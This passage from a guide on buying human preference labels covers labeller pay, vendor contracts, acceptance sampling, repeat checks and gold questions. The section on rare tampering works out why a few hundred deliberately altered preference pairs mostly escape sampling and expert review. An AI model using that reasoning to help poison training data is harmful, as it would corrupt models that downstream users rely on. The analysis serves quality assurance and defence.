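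The bonus rule may have weakened the effect. Someone who is right 67% of the time has about a 36% chance of reaching the 80% mark on six ratings, but only about a 12% chance on 25, which took roughly an hour in the researchers' first experiment. Raters could therefore improve their chance of a bonus by rating fewer items. Many people would earn the bonus by luck on a short test, and an 80% mark may look out of reach to someone who usually gets two thirds right.

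None of these experiments paid people for preference labels. The closest may be an older study, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which bonuses made people spend longer judging how relevant résumés were and do it better. For subjective decisions, *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying people in studies of human decisions made with AI, suggests judging performance by answers to open-ended questions. In labelling, this would mean rewarding people for the reasons they write for their choices, which is risky because a chatbot can write them.

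A buyer can cheaply test whether a bonus is likely to help. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at a flat rate and plotting the time each person spends against the quality of their work. For preference pairs, the buyer could measure quality by agreement with trusted labellers and plot each topic separately. If people who spend longer on medical questions agree with doctors no more often than those who work faster, they probably lack the medical knowledge, and the buyer should spend the bonus money on finding doctors.

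### Writing the terms into a vendor's contract

When a buyer hires labellers through a vendor, the buyer's payment terms reach the labellers only if the vendor passes them on. A vendor could collect a bonus for quality while rushing its labellers and paying them by the task. The buyer can guard against this by setting labellers' terms in the contract, for example by requiring the vendor to pay them for all reading time and give them a share of any quality bonus.

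A vendor's overall quality is easier to measure than one person's. If 500 careful labellers each answer 20 gold questions, chance typically moves the share of right answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about five points for a single labeller. An average η of 0.8 would lower the share from 95% to 86%, a drop far too large to be chance. The buyer could therefore tie the price to the result, and luck would have little effect on what the vendor receives. Labels made at η = 0.8 are worth at most 64% as much as careful ones, so a fair rule would cut the price by about 4% for each point below 95%.

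A holdback is the part of the price that the buyer keeps until a batch passes its test. Lambert describes a $500,000 contract with six weekly batches, or about $83,000 a batch. Suppose careless work would save the vendor $8,000 per batch, and the buyer's test fails 70% of careless batches and 5% of good ones. To make careful work worthwhile, the holdback has to exceed $8,000 / (0.70 − 0.05), or about $12,300, which is 15% of the price. If the test fails only 20% of careless batches, the holdback has to exceed $53,000, or 64% of the price. Few small vendors could accept that, because they have to pay their labellers in the meantime.

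A rework clause requires the vendor to relabel a failed batch at its own expense. The buyer gets usable data, but gets it late. The vendor may also correct only the pairs it knows the buyer checked. To prevent this, the buyer can keep secret which pairs it checked, require different labellers to redo the work, and test the relabelled batch with new gold questions.

A refund clause covers faults that the buyer discovers after paying in full, such as labellers secretly using chatbots. For it to work, the buyer and vendor have to agree in advance on a deadline, a test for faults and the size of the refund. The buyer also needs a code for each labeller so that it can find everything that person labelled. Even then, the buyer can't recover more than the vendor can pay, and the harm to a model may cost far more than the labels did.

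Audit rights let the buyer examine records that would support such a claim, including working times, gold-question results for each labeller, dismissals and any subcontracting. The buyer should also have the right to insert its own gold questions without telling the vendor which they are. Otherwise, the vendor could give those questions to its best labellers.

All these clauses give the vendor a reason to hide any faults it finds. Suppose a vendor discovers that one of its labellers guessed on 5,000 pairs. Replacing those pairs at $10 each would cost $50,000. If the buyer has only a 10% chance of discovering the guessing itself, staying silent is cheaper for the vendor on average unless exposure would cost it more than $500,000, the price of the whole contract in Lambert's example.

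The buyer can reduce the vendor's cost of reporting problems. If the buyer pays 80% of the replacement cost whenever the vendor reports a problem promptly, reporting costs the vendor only $10,000, and an expected loss of $100,000 if a hidden problem is exposed is enough to deter the vendor from staying silent. This cost sharing needs a limit, because a vendor that can pass on most of the cost of its failures has less reason to prevent them. The buyer could share the cost only while reported faults affect, say, less than 2% of a batch.

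A vendor can also avoid having faults to report by not looking for them, and a clause that punishes only concealment won't prevent that. The buyer can require a minimum number of internal checks, pay for them separately, and promise not to count dismissals against the vendor. It can then compare the faults the vendor reports with those it finds by inspecting a random sample itself.

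## How many labels must be inspected to catch a bad lot?

A buyer that inspects part of a delivery has to decide how many labels to check and how many errors to tolerate. Engineers at the Bell Telephone System developed acceptance sampling for manufactured parts in the 1920s. The method, described in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929), uses a random sample to decide whether to accept a whole delivery. If 5% of the items in a lot are defective, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one defect. Preference labels need many more inspections, because an expert who disagrees with a label hasn't shown that it is wrong. The method is nearly useless for detecting a few hundred altered labels.

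### Two numbers and two risks

A lot is a batch that the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole. The buyer inspects n items drawn at random and accepts the lot if the number of defective items is at most c, the acceptance number. Because the sample is random, there is some chance of rejecting a good lot, called the producer's risk, and some chance of accepting a bad one, called the consumer's risk. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10%, respectively, as the usual values.

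*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives the example of a lot of 1,000 parts from a factory where 0.45% of parts are normally defective. The buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defective. If a lot fails, someone inspects the rest of it and replaces the defective parts. Many combinations of sample size (n) and number of defects allowed in the sample (c) give the buyer this protection, so the best is the one that needs the least inspection overall.

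| Sample size n | Acceptance number c | Chance that a normal lot fails | Average parts inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The best plan is to inspect 170 parts and allow two defects. On average, the buyer then inspects 170 parts plus 4.2% of the remaining 830, or about 205. A sample of 75 fails so many normal lots that the average rises to 340.

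An operating characteristic curve shows how likely a plan is to accept lots with different defect rates. If the lot is much larger than the sample and a share p of its items are defective, then

P(accept) = Σ [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c

*Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives acceptance rates for a plan in which the buyer inspects 52 items and accepts the lot if at most three are defective (n = 52, c = 3). A buyer using this plan would accept 99.8% of lots with a 1% defect rate, 74% of lots with a 5% rate and 22% of lots with a 10% rate.

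### When a single defect is enough to reject

The simplest plan rejects a lot if the sample contains any defect at all. A random item is good with probability 1 − p, so n items are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, that probability must be 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Defect rate the buyer wants to catch | Items to inspect |
|---|---|
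| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For low defect rates, n is about 3/p, so a defect that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many inspections to find.

Plans that allow no defects often reject lots from good suppliers, despite what Chirico (2018), in *Using MIL-STD-105 As a Process Control Procedure*, calls their "undeniable emotional appeal". If a buyer inspects 59 items and allows no defects, a lot with only 1% defective has a 45% chance of being rejected. Inspecting 153 items and allowing three defects reduces that chance to 7%, and still catches 95% of lots with 5% defective.

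### Why the size of the lot hardly matters

The sample a buyer needs grows much more slowly than the lot, because each randomly drawn item has the same chance p of being defective whether the lot contains a thousand items or a million. Lot size matters only because the buyer doesn't put inspected items back, so a sample of a given size leaves a smaller share of a small lot unchecked. To catch a 1% defect rate, the buyer needs 258 items from a lot of 1,000, 294 from a lot of 10,000 and 299 from a lot of a million.

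A larger lot puts more money at risk in one decision. For this reason Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, rejects fixing the risks of accepting a bad lot and rejecting a good one without regard to lot size. A buyer might accept a 10% chance of taking a bad lot that costs $1,000, but inspect a larger sample from a $500,000 lot to make that chance much lower.

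### Changing the plan as results come in

The US military used acceptance sampling widely during the Second World War, and its tables later became the standard MIL-STD-105. The current international tables are in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Buyers look up a sampling plan by lot size and by the acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate they consider acceptable. The tables are designed for a continuing series of lots, and buyers adjust their inspections to the supplier's record.

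Brown and Rutemiller's *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling* describes the rules in the 1963 military version. A buyer starts with normal inspection. If it rejects two of five consecutive lots, it switches to tightened inspection, usually with the same n but a smaller c. It returns to normal after accepting five lots in a row, but stops accepting lots based on samples if ten consecutive lots remain on tightened inspection. After ten accepted lots with very few defects, it may switch to reduced inspection, with a much smaller sample. The 2026 ISO standard also lets buyers skip inspection of some randomly chosen lots when the supplier has a very good record.

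Brown and Rutemiller calculated how often buyers would accept lots in the long run under these rules when the quality limit is 0.4%. Under one plan with larger samples, buyers accept 98% of lots exactly at the limit and 13% of lots with three times as many defects. With smaller samples, they accept only 83% to 86% of lots at the limit. Japanese manufacturers criticised the rules as too severe on acceptable work.

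These rules are too slow for many labelling contracts. The contract Lambert describes has only six weekly batches, so it would end before the buyer had accepted the ten lots needed for reduced inspection. The buyer could divide the work into daily lots, but each would need its own sample.

A buyer can also save effort within a single lot by stopping when the result is clear. The sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in 1943 does this by keeping a running score. Suppose the buyer uses gold questions to distinguish full care, with 5% wrong answers, from an effort level η of 0.8, with 14% wrong. With the usual risks, a fixed sample needs about 90 questions. In the sequential test, each answer changes the score as follows:

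Wrong answer: add ln(0.14 / 0.05), or 1.03

Right answer: subtract ln(0.95 / 0.86), or 0.10

The buyer accepts the lot when the score falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95), or −2.25, and rejects it when the score reaches ln(0.90 / 0.05), or 2.89. The buyer can accept after 23 questions if every answer is right, or reject after three if every answer is wrong. On average, the test takes about 46 questions with careful labellers and 41 with those at η = 0.8, roughly half as many as the fixed sample requires.

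Klie, Haladjian and colleagues tested such plans on two public language datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted (*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, 2024). Their stricter plan was designed to accept lots with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. In a dataset with 6.4% errors, the sequential test took about 92 inspections on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. The other dataset had 2% errors, which is between the two targets, and the sequential test still took about 462 inspections, compared with 682. Klie and colleagues recommend a maximum sample size, because testing a borderline lot can otherwise continue until the buyer has inspected every label.

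Deciding whether to accept a lot takes fewer inspections than measuring its error rate. According to Klie and colleagues, an error rate of 5% in a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. A buyer who wants to adjust the price for measured quality therefore needs a larger sample than one who only wants to accept or reject the lot.

### Deming's case against sampling

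The statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work with Japanese manufacturers, thought companies relied too much on inspection. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he wrote that acceptance sampling "does not build quality that is not already there". He wanted managers to improve the process that produces the defects.

His objection is strongest when the process is stable, meaning that defects occur at random at a constant rate. Suppose every item has a 5% chance of being defective, independent of the others. A buyer that inspects 52 items from each lot and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective will reject about a quarter of the lots. But the uninspected items in the rejected lots are, on average, as good as those in the accepted lots, because only chance determined which lots were rejected.

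For a stable process, Deming recommended inspecting either everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains how to choose. If k₁ is the cost of inspecting one item and k₂ is the cost of letting a defective one through, the break-even defect rate is k₁/k₂. The buyer should inspect nothing if the defect rate is below k₁/k₂ and everything if it is above. For example, a television maker spends $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one, so the break-even rate is 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits are faulty, so testing them all wastes about $17.76 on each 60-circuit set.

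In labelling, the cost of accepting a bad label (k₂) may be smaller than the cost of inspecting one (k₁). At η = 0.8, 20 of every 100 labels are guesses, and the 100 together are worth about 64 careful ones. If a label costs $10, the guesses cost the buyer about $360, or $18 each. An expert's inspection could easily cost $20, so the break-even rate would be above 100%. At these prices, inspecting every label for ordinary carelessness would cost more than it saves, and the buyer would do better to buy more labels. Tampering could make k₂ far larger, but nobody knows by how much. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of Deming's rule but points out that even manufacturers struggle to estimate the cost of an accepted defect.

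The best reply to Deming is that labelling is unlikely to be stable. A former manager said that Scale AI's staff put 800 spammers on one team, which must have sharply changed the quality of that team's work. Sampling can detect such a change. Even under Deming's rule, a buyer that otherwise inspects nothing must check enough items to know that the process is still stable.

His rule also assumes a fixed defect rate, but a vendor that knows nobody is checking may let it rise. ISO says its sampling system is meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to maintain quality. Dodge and Romig found that the prospect of costly full inspection led factories to control quality during production. Random sampling can therefore be worth paying for even if the lots it rejects are no worse than the others, because the threat of rejection gives the vendor a reason to keep its labellers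 careful.

### What happens when the inspector makes mistakes?

ISO recommends its tables for records and administrative work as well as manufactured goods, so labels seem a natural use. But Dodge and Romig assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect. If an inspector misses a share m of defects and wrongly flags a share f of good items, the defect rate the buyer observes is

observed rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

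The table shows how NIST's plan, which calls for 52 inspections and allows up to three defects, performs if the inspector misses 20% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of good items.

| True defect rate | Chance of acceptance, perfect inspector | Chance of acceptance, inspector who errs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 74% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 65% |
| 3% | 93% | 47% |
| 5% | 74% | 32% |
| 10% | 22% | 10% |

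Inspectors' mistakes flatten the curve, so the plan is worse at separating good lots from bad ones. A rule that allows no defects is affected most. If an inspector wrongly flags just 1% of good items, a flawless lot has a 45% chance of failing a check of 59 items and a 95% chance of failing a check of 299.

Preference labels are much harder to inspect than this because careful people disagree. On pairs where 83% of careful people prefer the same answer, an expert will disagree with about 28% of careful labels and 50% of guesses. If the buyer counts disagreements as defects, f is 28% and m is 50%, so a lot made with full care has an observed defect rate of 28%, and one made at η = 0.8 has a rate of 33%. To separate these two lots with the usual risks, an expert would need to judge about 950 pairs, and the buyer would reject the lot if the expert disagreed with more than about 290 labels. At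 ten minutes a pair, this would take one person four weeks.

The buyer also has to know in advance how often careful people disagree on these pairs. If the pairs are slightly harder than expected and careful people disagree on 32% of them, the same test will reject a carefully labeled lot more than 80% of the time. A vendor could reasonably refuse to pay a penalty on that evidence. The buyer can reduce the risk of wrongly rejecting a lot by having two trusted people label the same sample and measuring how often they disagree.

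### Clustered errors and predictable samples

Klie and colleagues assume that errors are independent, but a careless labeller can produce hundreds of them. This is a problem if the buyer checks only a few people's work to save effort, but not if the buyer draws each label at random from the whole lot. Suppose five of 50 labellers guess on everything. A random sample of 59 labels will almost certainly include some of their guesses, but 59 labels taken from only three people have a 28% chance of including any.

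Repeated prompts can cause the same problem. If a lot contains ten pairs built from one confusing prompt, a labeller who misunderstands it may get all ten wrong. The buyer learns less from checking those ten pairs than from checking ten pairs built from different prompts.

The method also fails if the vendor can predict which labels the buyer will inspect. If the buyer always checks the first 100 rows of each file, the vendor can put its best work there. Even if the vendor can recognise only half of the pairs the buyer will check, making sure those are right lowers the observed defect rate in a lot with 10% defects to 5%. Under NIST's plan, this raises the chance of acceptance from 22% to 74%. The buyer can prevent this by choosing the sample at random after the labels arrive.

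A vendor can also get a bad lot accepted by resubmitting it unchanged after each rejection. If the buyer draws a new sample each time, a lot with 10% defects has about a 72% chance of passing within five attempts. The buyer should therefore compare the returned labels with the originals to see what changed, and inspect a returned lot more strictly than a new one.

### Sampling by labeller

ISO tells users with several producers or production processes to apply its standard to each one separately, and Dodge and Romig advised against mixing items made under different conditions in the same lot. People labelling at home have different skills and habits, so they are more like many small producers than one factory. This suggests treating each person's work as a separate lot.

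Suppose 50 people do equal shares of a job and one of them guesses every time. Disagreement with an expert across the whole lot rises only from 28.2% to 28.7%, a change too small to detect even with 950 comparisons. But the expert disagrees with half of the guesser's labels. With the usual risks, about 40 comparisons per person are enough to tell someone who always guesses from a careful labeller. Seven gold questions per person are enough if the buyer allows one wrong answer.

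Asking each of the 50 people seven gold questions takes 350 questions in total. About two of the 49 careful labellers will fail by chance, so the buyer should retest people before dismissing them. A careful person has about a 1 in 500 chance of failing two such tests in a row. But the seven-question test won't catch someone who is careless on a fifth of the pairs, because that takes about 90 gold questions per person.

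Sampling by labeller suits a small, steady workforce. NVIDIA's data came from more than 6,400 people, who averaged about 20 to 30 labels each. Most of them produced too few labels for an expert to make 40 comparisons, and giving each person seven gold questions would mean about 45,000 questions in total. With such a workforce, the buyer could group labels by subject, recruitment channel or week, and inspect some from every group. A labeller's code identifies an account, which several people may share.

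### Why rare tampering slips through

A sample large enough to detect careless labeling may contain almost no tampered labels. If someone alters 200 pairs in a purchase of 40,000, the buyer has to inspect about 600 pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered pair. At ten minutes per pair, the inspection takes 100 hours.

Even then, the expert probably won't recognise the tampering. An expert would disagree with about 169 of 600 honest labels. A sample of 600 would include about three tampered pairs on average, which would raise the expected number of disagreements only to about 171. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 11.

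Lot size matters here because the number of tampered pairs may stay the same as the purchase grows. If 200 altered pairs are hidden among a million, the buyer has to inspect about 15,000 pairs to have the same chance of including one. That would take one person 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

Manufacturers face a similar limit with very rare defects. Baudin considers a supplier that has delivered three defective parts in a million. Without inspection, the next lot of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of having no defects. If the buyer inspects 260 parts and finds them all good, the chance that the rest of the lot has no defects rises only to 99.7%. Dodge and Romig themselves thought sampling might be unsuitable where a requirement is vital to how the product works and full inspection is feasible.

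Concentrating on one subject helps if the buyer guesses the right one. Suppose the 200 altered pairs are among 400 about a particular company. Expert disagreement on that subject would then be about 50% instead of 28%, and about 40 comparisons would usually reveal the difference. But checking a thousand possible subjects this way would take 40,000 comparisons, which equals the number of pairs in the whole purchase.

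## How can one labeller's work be judged when there is no right answer?

A buyer who suspects one labeller of carelessness can have an expert label the same pairs, show the labeller some pairs twice, or mix in gold questions, which have preset answers. Repeated pairs can expose guessing with far fewer items than expert re-labelling, but anyone who follows a fixed shortcut passes this check. Gold questions catch some of these shortcuts if chosen well, but they also penalise careful people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

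### Having an expert label the same pairs

The buyer draws a random sample of the labeller's finished pairs, has an expert judge them without seeing the labels, and counts how often the two agree. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate how often to expect agreement. On a single pair, let p be the chance that a careful labeller picks answer A, and pₑ the chance that the expert does. Then

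c = 4 × (p − ½) × (pₑ − ½)

If both people are certain to pick the same answer, c is 1. If either is equally likely to pick A or B, c is 0, and if their tastes point in opposite directions, it is negative. With c̄ as the average over all pairs,

P(expert and labeller agree) = (1 + c̄η) / 2

A low c̄ can mean that the pairs are close or that the expert and the labeller like different things. The experts in the study by Lv and colleagues agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, which corresponds to a c̄ of about 0.43.

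Suppose c̄ is 0.4. A fully careful labeller then agrees with the expert 70% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 agrees 66% of the time. If a₁ and a₀ are these two rates, the number of pairs needed to tell the labellers apart is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(a₁(1 − a₁)) + 1.282 × √(a₀(1 − a₀))) / (a₁ − a₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 set a 5% risk of failing the careful labeller and a 10% risk of passing the careless one. The test then needs about 1,160 pairs. At ten minutes per pair, the expert would need 193 hours to judge one labeller, who might produce only 1,000 labels in a week.

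The test needs more comparisons when the expert's tastes differ from the labeller's. On pairs where 83% of careful people prefer the same answer, c̄ is 0.44 and the test needs about 950 comparisons. If the expert and the labeller have opposite tastes on 15% of those pairs, it needs more than 2,100.

Liu and colleagues also calculated the fewest pairs a buyer would have to inspect per labeller, even with a test that uses the exact share of careful people who would prefer each answer. On three of four public datasets, the minimum was roughly 100 to 500 pairs. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear favourite. The researchers estimated the shares from reward models and existing ratings, without an expert, so these figures are a best case, and a real expert would need more pairs.

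Knowing what share of careful people prefer each answer helps because some disagreements are much stronger evidence of guessing than others. If 98% of careful people prefer A, a labeller who guesses at random is 25 times as likely to choose B as one who judges carefully. If only 60% prefer A, the guesser is just 1.25 times as likely to choose B. An expert who only counts disagreements gives both cases the same weight.

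Some disagreements even come from people who thought hard. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026)

 and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, all examine what shapes such judgements. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, probably because they were undecided. An expert's disagreement count would make them look careless.

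Liu and colleagues also object that a buyer who can afford this much expert time could pay the experts to label the pairs instead, and would then need a way to check the experts.

### Showing the same pair twice

In a repeat check, the buyer hides duplicates of some pairs in the labeller's later work and counts how often the two labels match. This compares the labeller's judgement with their own earlier one instead of an expert's, so differences in taste between people don't affect the result.

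Careful people sometimes change their minds, and Liu and colleagues call this honest inconsistency δ (delta). A careful labeller gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2, while a guesser does so half the time. Together these give

P(labels match) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful labeller's labels match 95% of the time, and a labeller with η = 0.8 has labels that match 86% of the time. The formula for n then gives about 80 repeats instead of 1,160 expert comparisons. An exact calculation gives about 90, as it did for gold questions with the same two rates. If a label costs $10 and an expert's inspection costs $20, the buyer pays $800 instead of $23,200.

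The formula holds if a labeller reads a given pair with the same care both times. If attention instead varies independently between readings, the labels match more often than chance only when both readings are careful, so η² replaces η. The careless labeller's match rate then drops to 79%, and 30 to 40 repeats are enough.

This all depends on δ being small, which Liu and colleagues assume rather than measure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports evidence that it may be large. Its participants favoured the same answer after three days in only 68% of cases, which would put δ at 0.64 if they were fully careful both times. The repeat check would then need about 1,470 items, more than expert re-labelling would need with c̄ = 0.4. That estimate of δ is rough, because participants could declare ties and some may have been careless. Still, the inconsistency led the researchers to drop slight preferences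 and test their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong one.

In general, repeat checks are more informative than expert comparisons only when people agree with themselves more often than the expert agrees with them (1 − δ > c̄). The buyer also needs a good estimate of δ, since a fully careful person with δ = 0.28 has the same 86% match rate as the careless labeller in the example.

Some pairs are bad choices for repetition. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A stock greeting gives a reader almost no basis for a preference, so these ratings are little help in predicting how that person would judge two pieces of medical advice. A buyer should repeat pairs on which a careful person could plausibly form a stable opinion.

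### Shortcuts that pass a repeat check

The main objection to repeat checks is that a labeller can be consistent without being careful. A labeller who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time, beating the careful labeller's 95%. This is a realistic shortcut for written answers. *Same Words, Different Judgments* reports that people who read answers were more sensitive to length than people who listened to them.

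Expert re-labelling would catch a labeller who looks only at length and always picks the longer answer. Suppose most careful people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs, and 83% of them share the majority's view on each pair. This labeller would then agree with a typical expert about 63% of the time, compared with 72% for a careful labeller, and about 250 comparisons are enough to tell them apart. Showing the labeller the same pairs again would not catch them, however many pairs were repeated, because they would pick the longer answer each time.

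A labeller who copies a chatbot's choices can pass both tests. *TaP* (2025) compared labels on 300 pairs and found that people agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and with language models about as often or more. The models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Chatbots do less well on difficult pairs, such as those of Lv and colleagues, but a labeller who asks the same chatbot about a pair twice will usually get the same answer.

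Memory also weakens the check. Suppose labellers remember half of the repeated pairs and give those the same label again. The careful labeller's match rate rises to 97.5% and the careless one's to 93%, which halves the gap between them. The buyer then needs about 170 repeats instead of 80.

A long delay before repeating a comparison makes it harder for the labeller to remember their first choice, and so does swapping the positions of the two answers. Swapping also exposes someone who always clicks on the left, because that person will choose a different answer the second time. It doesn't expose someone who favours longer answers.

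A repeat check also cannot show that a labeller has understood the job. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can label consistently, even if the buyer meant something else.

### What makes a good gold question?

A gold question needs a clear answer. If a share q of careful people get it right, a labeller with effort level η gets it right with probability ½ + η(q − ½). Telling η = 1 from η = 0.8 takes about 410 questions if q is 80%, but about 90 if q is 95%.

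Gold questions also have to look like the rest of the work, or labellers can save their attention for them. They are hard to disguise when most of the other pairs are close, but the buyer can hide them better by including plenty of other easy pairs. Even then, the score mainly measures care on easy pairs.

Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find candidate golden questions. The model estimates the probability P that people would prefer answer A, and the buyer keeps the pairs about which the model is most certain, which are those with the largest |P − ½|. They tested this on six datasets. On most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth.

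That is good enough for shortlisting candidate questions, but not for an answer key. If the recorded preference disagrees with the model on one candidate in ten, a test of 20 questions would contain about two with a wrong or disputed answer. Liu and colleagues recommend having human experts filter the candidates.

A buyer can also build gold questions without a reward model. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) filled a fifth of every task with comparisons on which earlier workers had overwhelmingly agreed. *QAScore* (2022), which had people rate machine-written questions, added deliberately bad versions. A buyer of preference data could similarly remove an essential step from a good answer and pair the damaged version with the original. The buyer then knows the right choice in advance, although clumsy damage would show labellers that they were being tested.

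*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. That many would easily expose someone who always guesses, but is too few to detect η = 0.8 reliably.

### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues compared gold questions with a common alternative, the obvious attention check, which tells people which answer to select. They asked 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were tests. For 45 people, these were gold questions that a reward model had picked. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular answer. Everyone knew that a bonus, worth half the base payment, depended on the test questions.

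The researchers then looked at the other seven pairs:

| Type of test | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Obvious attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The larger gap is weak evidence that gold questions are better at identifying careful people. The idea makes sense, because someone can follow a written instruction without comparing the answers. But the two gaps differ by about four points, less than a third of one question per person, and chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. Two questions also make a poor test, since a guesser has a one in four chance of getting both right.

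The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers kept only pairs on which a reward model strongly agreed with the recorded preference. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people who pass gold questions also judge carefully when the answer is less clear.

### When a model chooses the test

A reward model learns from earlier labels what people prefer. If the buyer uses it to choose gold questions, new labellers have to agree with the earlier ones to score well, even where the earlier ones were biased. Suppose the model has learned to overvalue length, and the longer answer is marked "right" in 18 of 20 gold questions. If the pass mark for a bonus is 17, a labeller who looks only at length would score 18 and earn it. A careful labeller would lose marks for choosing a shorter answer that was better.

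The Prolific experiment has the same weakness. Reward models helped select both the test questions and the pairs used to measure accuracy, so the results partly show that people who agree with a model on two questions also agree with a model on seven more.

Buyers can remove known biases from the gold questions. If the shorter answer is right in half of them, a labeller who always picks the longer one will score 50%, no better than guessing. Buyers can balance formatting and flattery in the same way. Independent experts can catch other errors by answering the questions without seeing the model's choice. Neither precaution stops labellers from using chatbots, which will probably do well on questions that another model finds easy.

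### Careful people with unusual tastes

A question that 95% of careful people answer the same way can still be unfair to the other 5%, especially if the same people are often in the minority. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 17, a typical careful labeller passes about 98% of the time. If a labeller's honest preference is the opposite of the answer key on two of the questions, the chance of passing falls to 79%, and with four it falls to 9%.

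The table shows the results to expect from different labellers. It assumes that c̄ is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, that the majority's favourite is the longer answer in 70% of ordinary pairs, and that the buyer swaps the answers in repeats and balances the gold questions for length.

| Labeller | Agrees with expert | Repeats match | Gold questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully careful | 70% | 95% | 95% |
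| Careless on a fifth of pairs | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 63% | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the left-hand answer | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Careful, with opposite tastes on a fifth of pairs | 62% | 95% | 77% |

The careful person with unusual tastes looks worse than the careless one when judged by the expert or by gold questions, and only the repeat check ranks them correctly. A buyer that dismisses people for low gold scores may therefore get labels that look cleaner but no longer represent everyone whose preferences it wanted. Gold questions about facts or clear instructions reduce this risk, though they reveal less about how people handle matters of taste.

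Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. In a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It isn't clear whether the new verdicts were better, and the researchers did not test whether such filtering improves a reward model.

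### When workers learn the questions

*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers who share information can work out which questions are tests and take care only over those. A bonus gives them more reason to do this. Test questions are easier to spot in a small pool because the same ones keep coming up.

Suppose a buyer asks three people to label each ordinary pair, but gives each labeller 20 gold questions from a pool of 100. If four members of a chat group have seen the same pair, it must be a gold question. If the group has 20 members, they could identify about 59 of the 100 gold questions this way. With a pool of 1,000, they would expect to identify fewer than one.

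A large pool of test questions is expensive but may still be good value. At ten minutes a question, an expert could check 1,000 candidate questions in 167 hours, less time than it takes to judge one labeller by re-labelling 1,160 pairs. The buyer can use the same questions for every labeller and retire those that have appeared often. Telling labellers which questions they got wrong can teach them what the buyer wants, but it also reveals which questions are tests, so the buyer should be careful about giving this feedback.

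### Using repeats and gold questions together

In the worked examples, a careful labeller scores 95% on both repeats and gold questions, and a labeller with η = 0.8 scores 86% on both. A mix of 45 repeats and 45 gold questions therefore detects ordinary carelessness about as well as 90 of either kind. For a labeller who produces 1,000 labels, these 90 questions add about 9% to the work.

The buyer should also look at the two scores separately. Low scores on both suggest guessing. If the labeller answers repeated questions consistently but gets the gold questions wrong, they may be using a shortcut, lack the necessary knowledge, or have unusual tastes. An expert can then read the gold questions they missed and ask them about their choices, which takes far less time than re-labelling a random sample. A labeller who copies a good chatbot would still score well on both.

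## Can labellers be checked against one another?

Buyers often have several people label the same pair, so they can compare labellers without an expert or test questions. These comparisons can show which labellers are less careful than the rest of a group, but not whether the group as a whole is careful. They fail badly when labellers take the same shortcut or use the same chatbot, because those labellers agree with one another more closely than careful people do.

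### What an agreement score measures

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 pairs and match on 72. If each picks the first answer half the time, they would match on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.44. If both pick the first answer 90% of the time, they would match on 82% by chance, and matching on 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. A buyer can keep chance agreement near 50% by shuffling the order of the answers.

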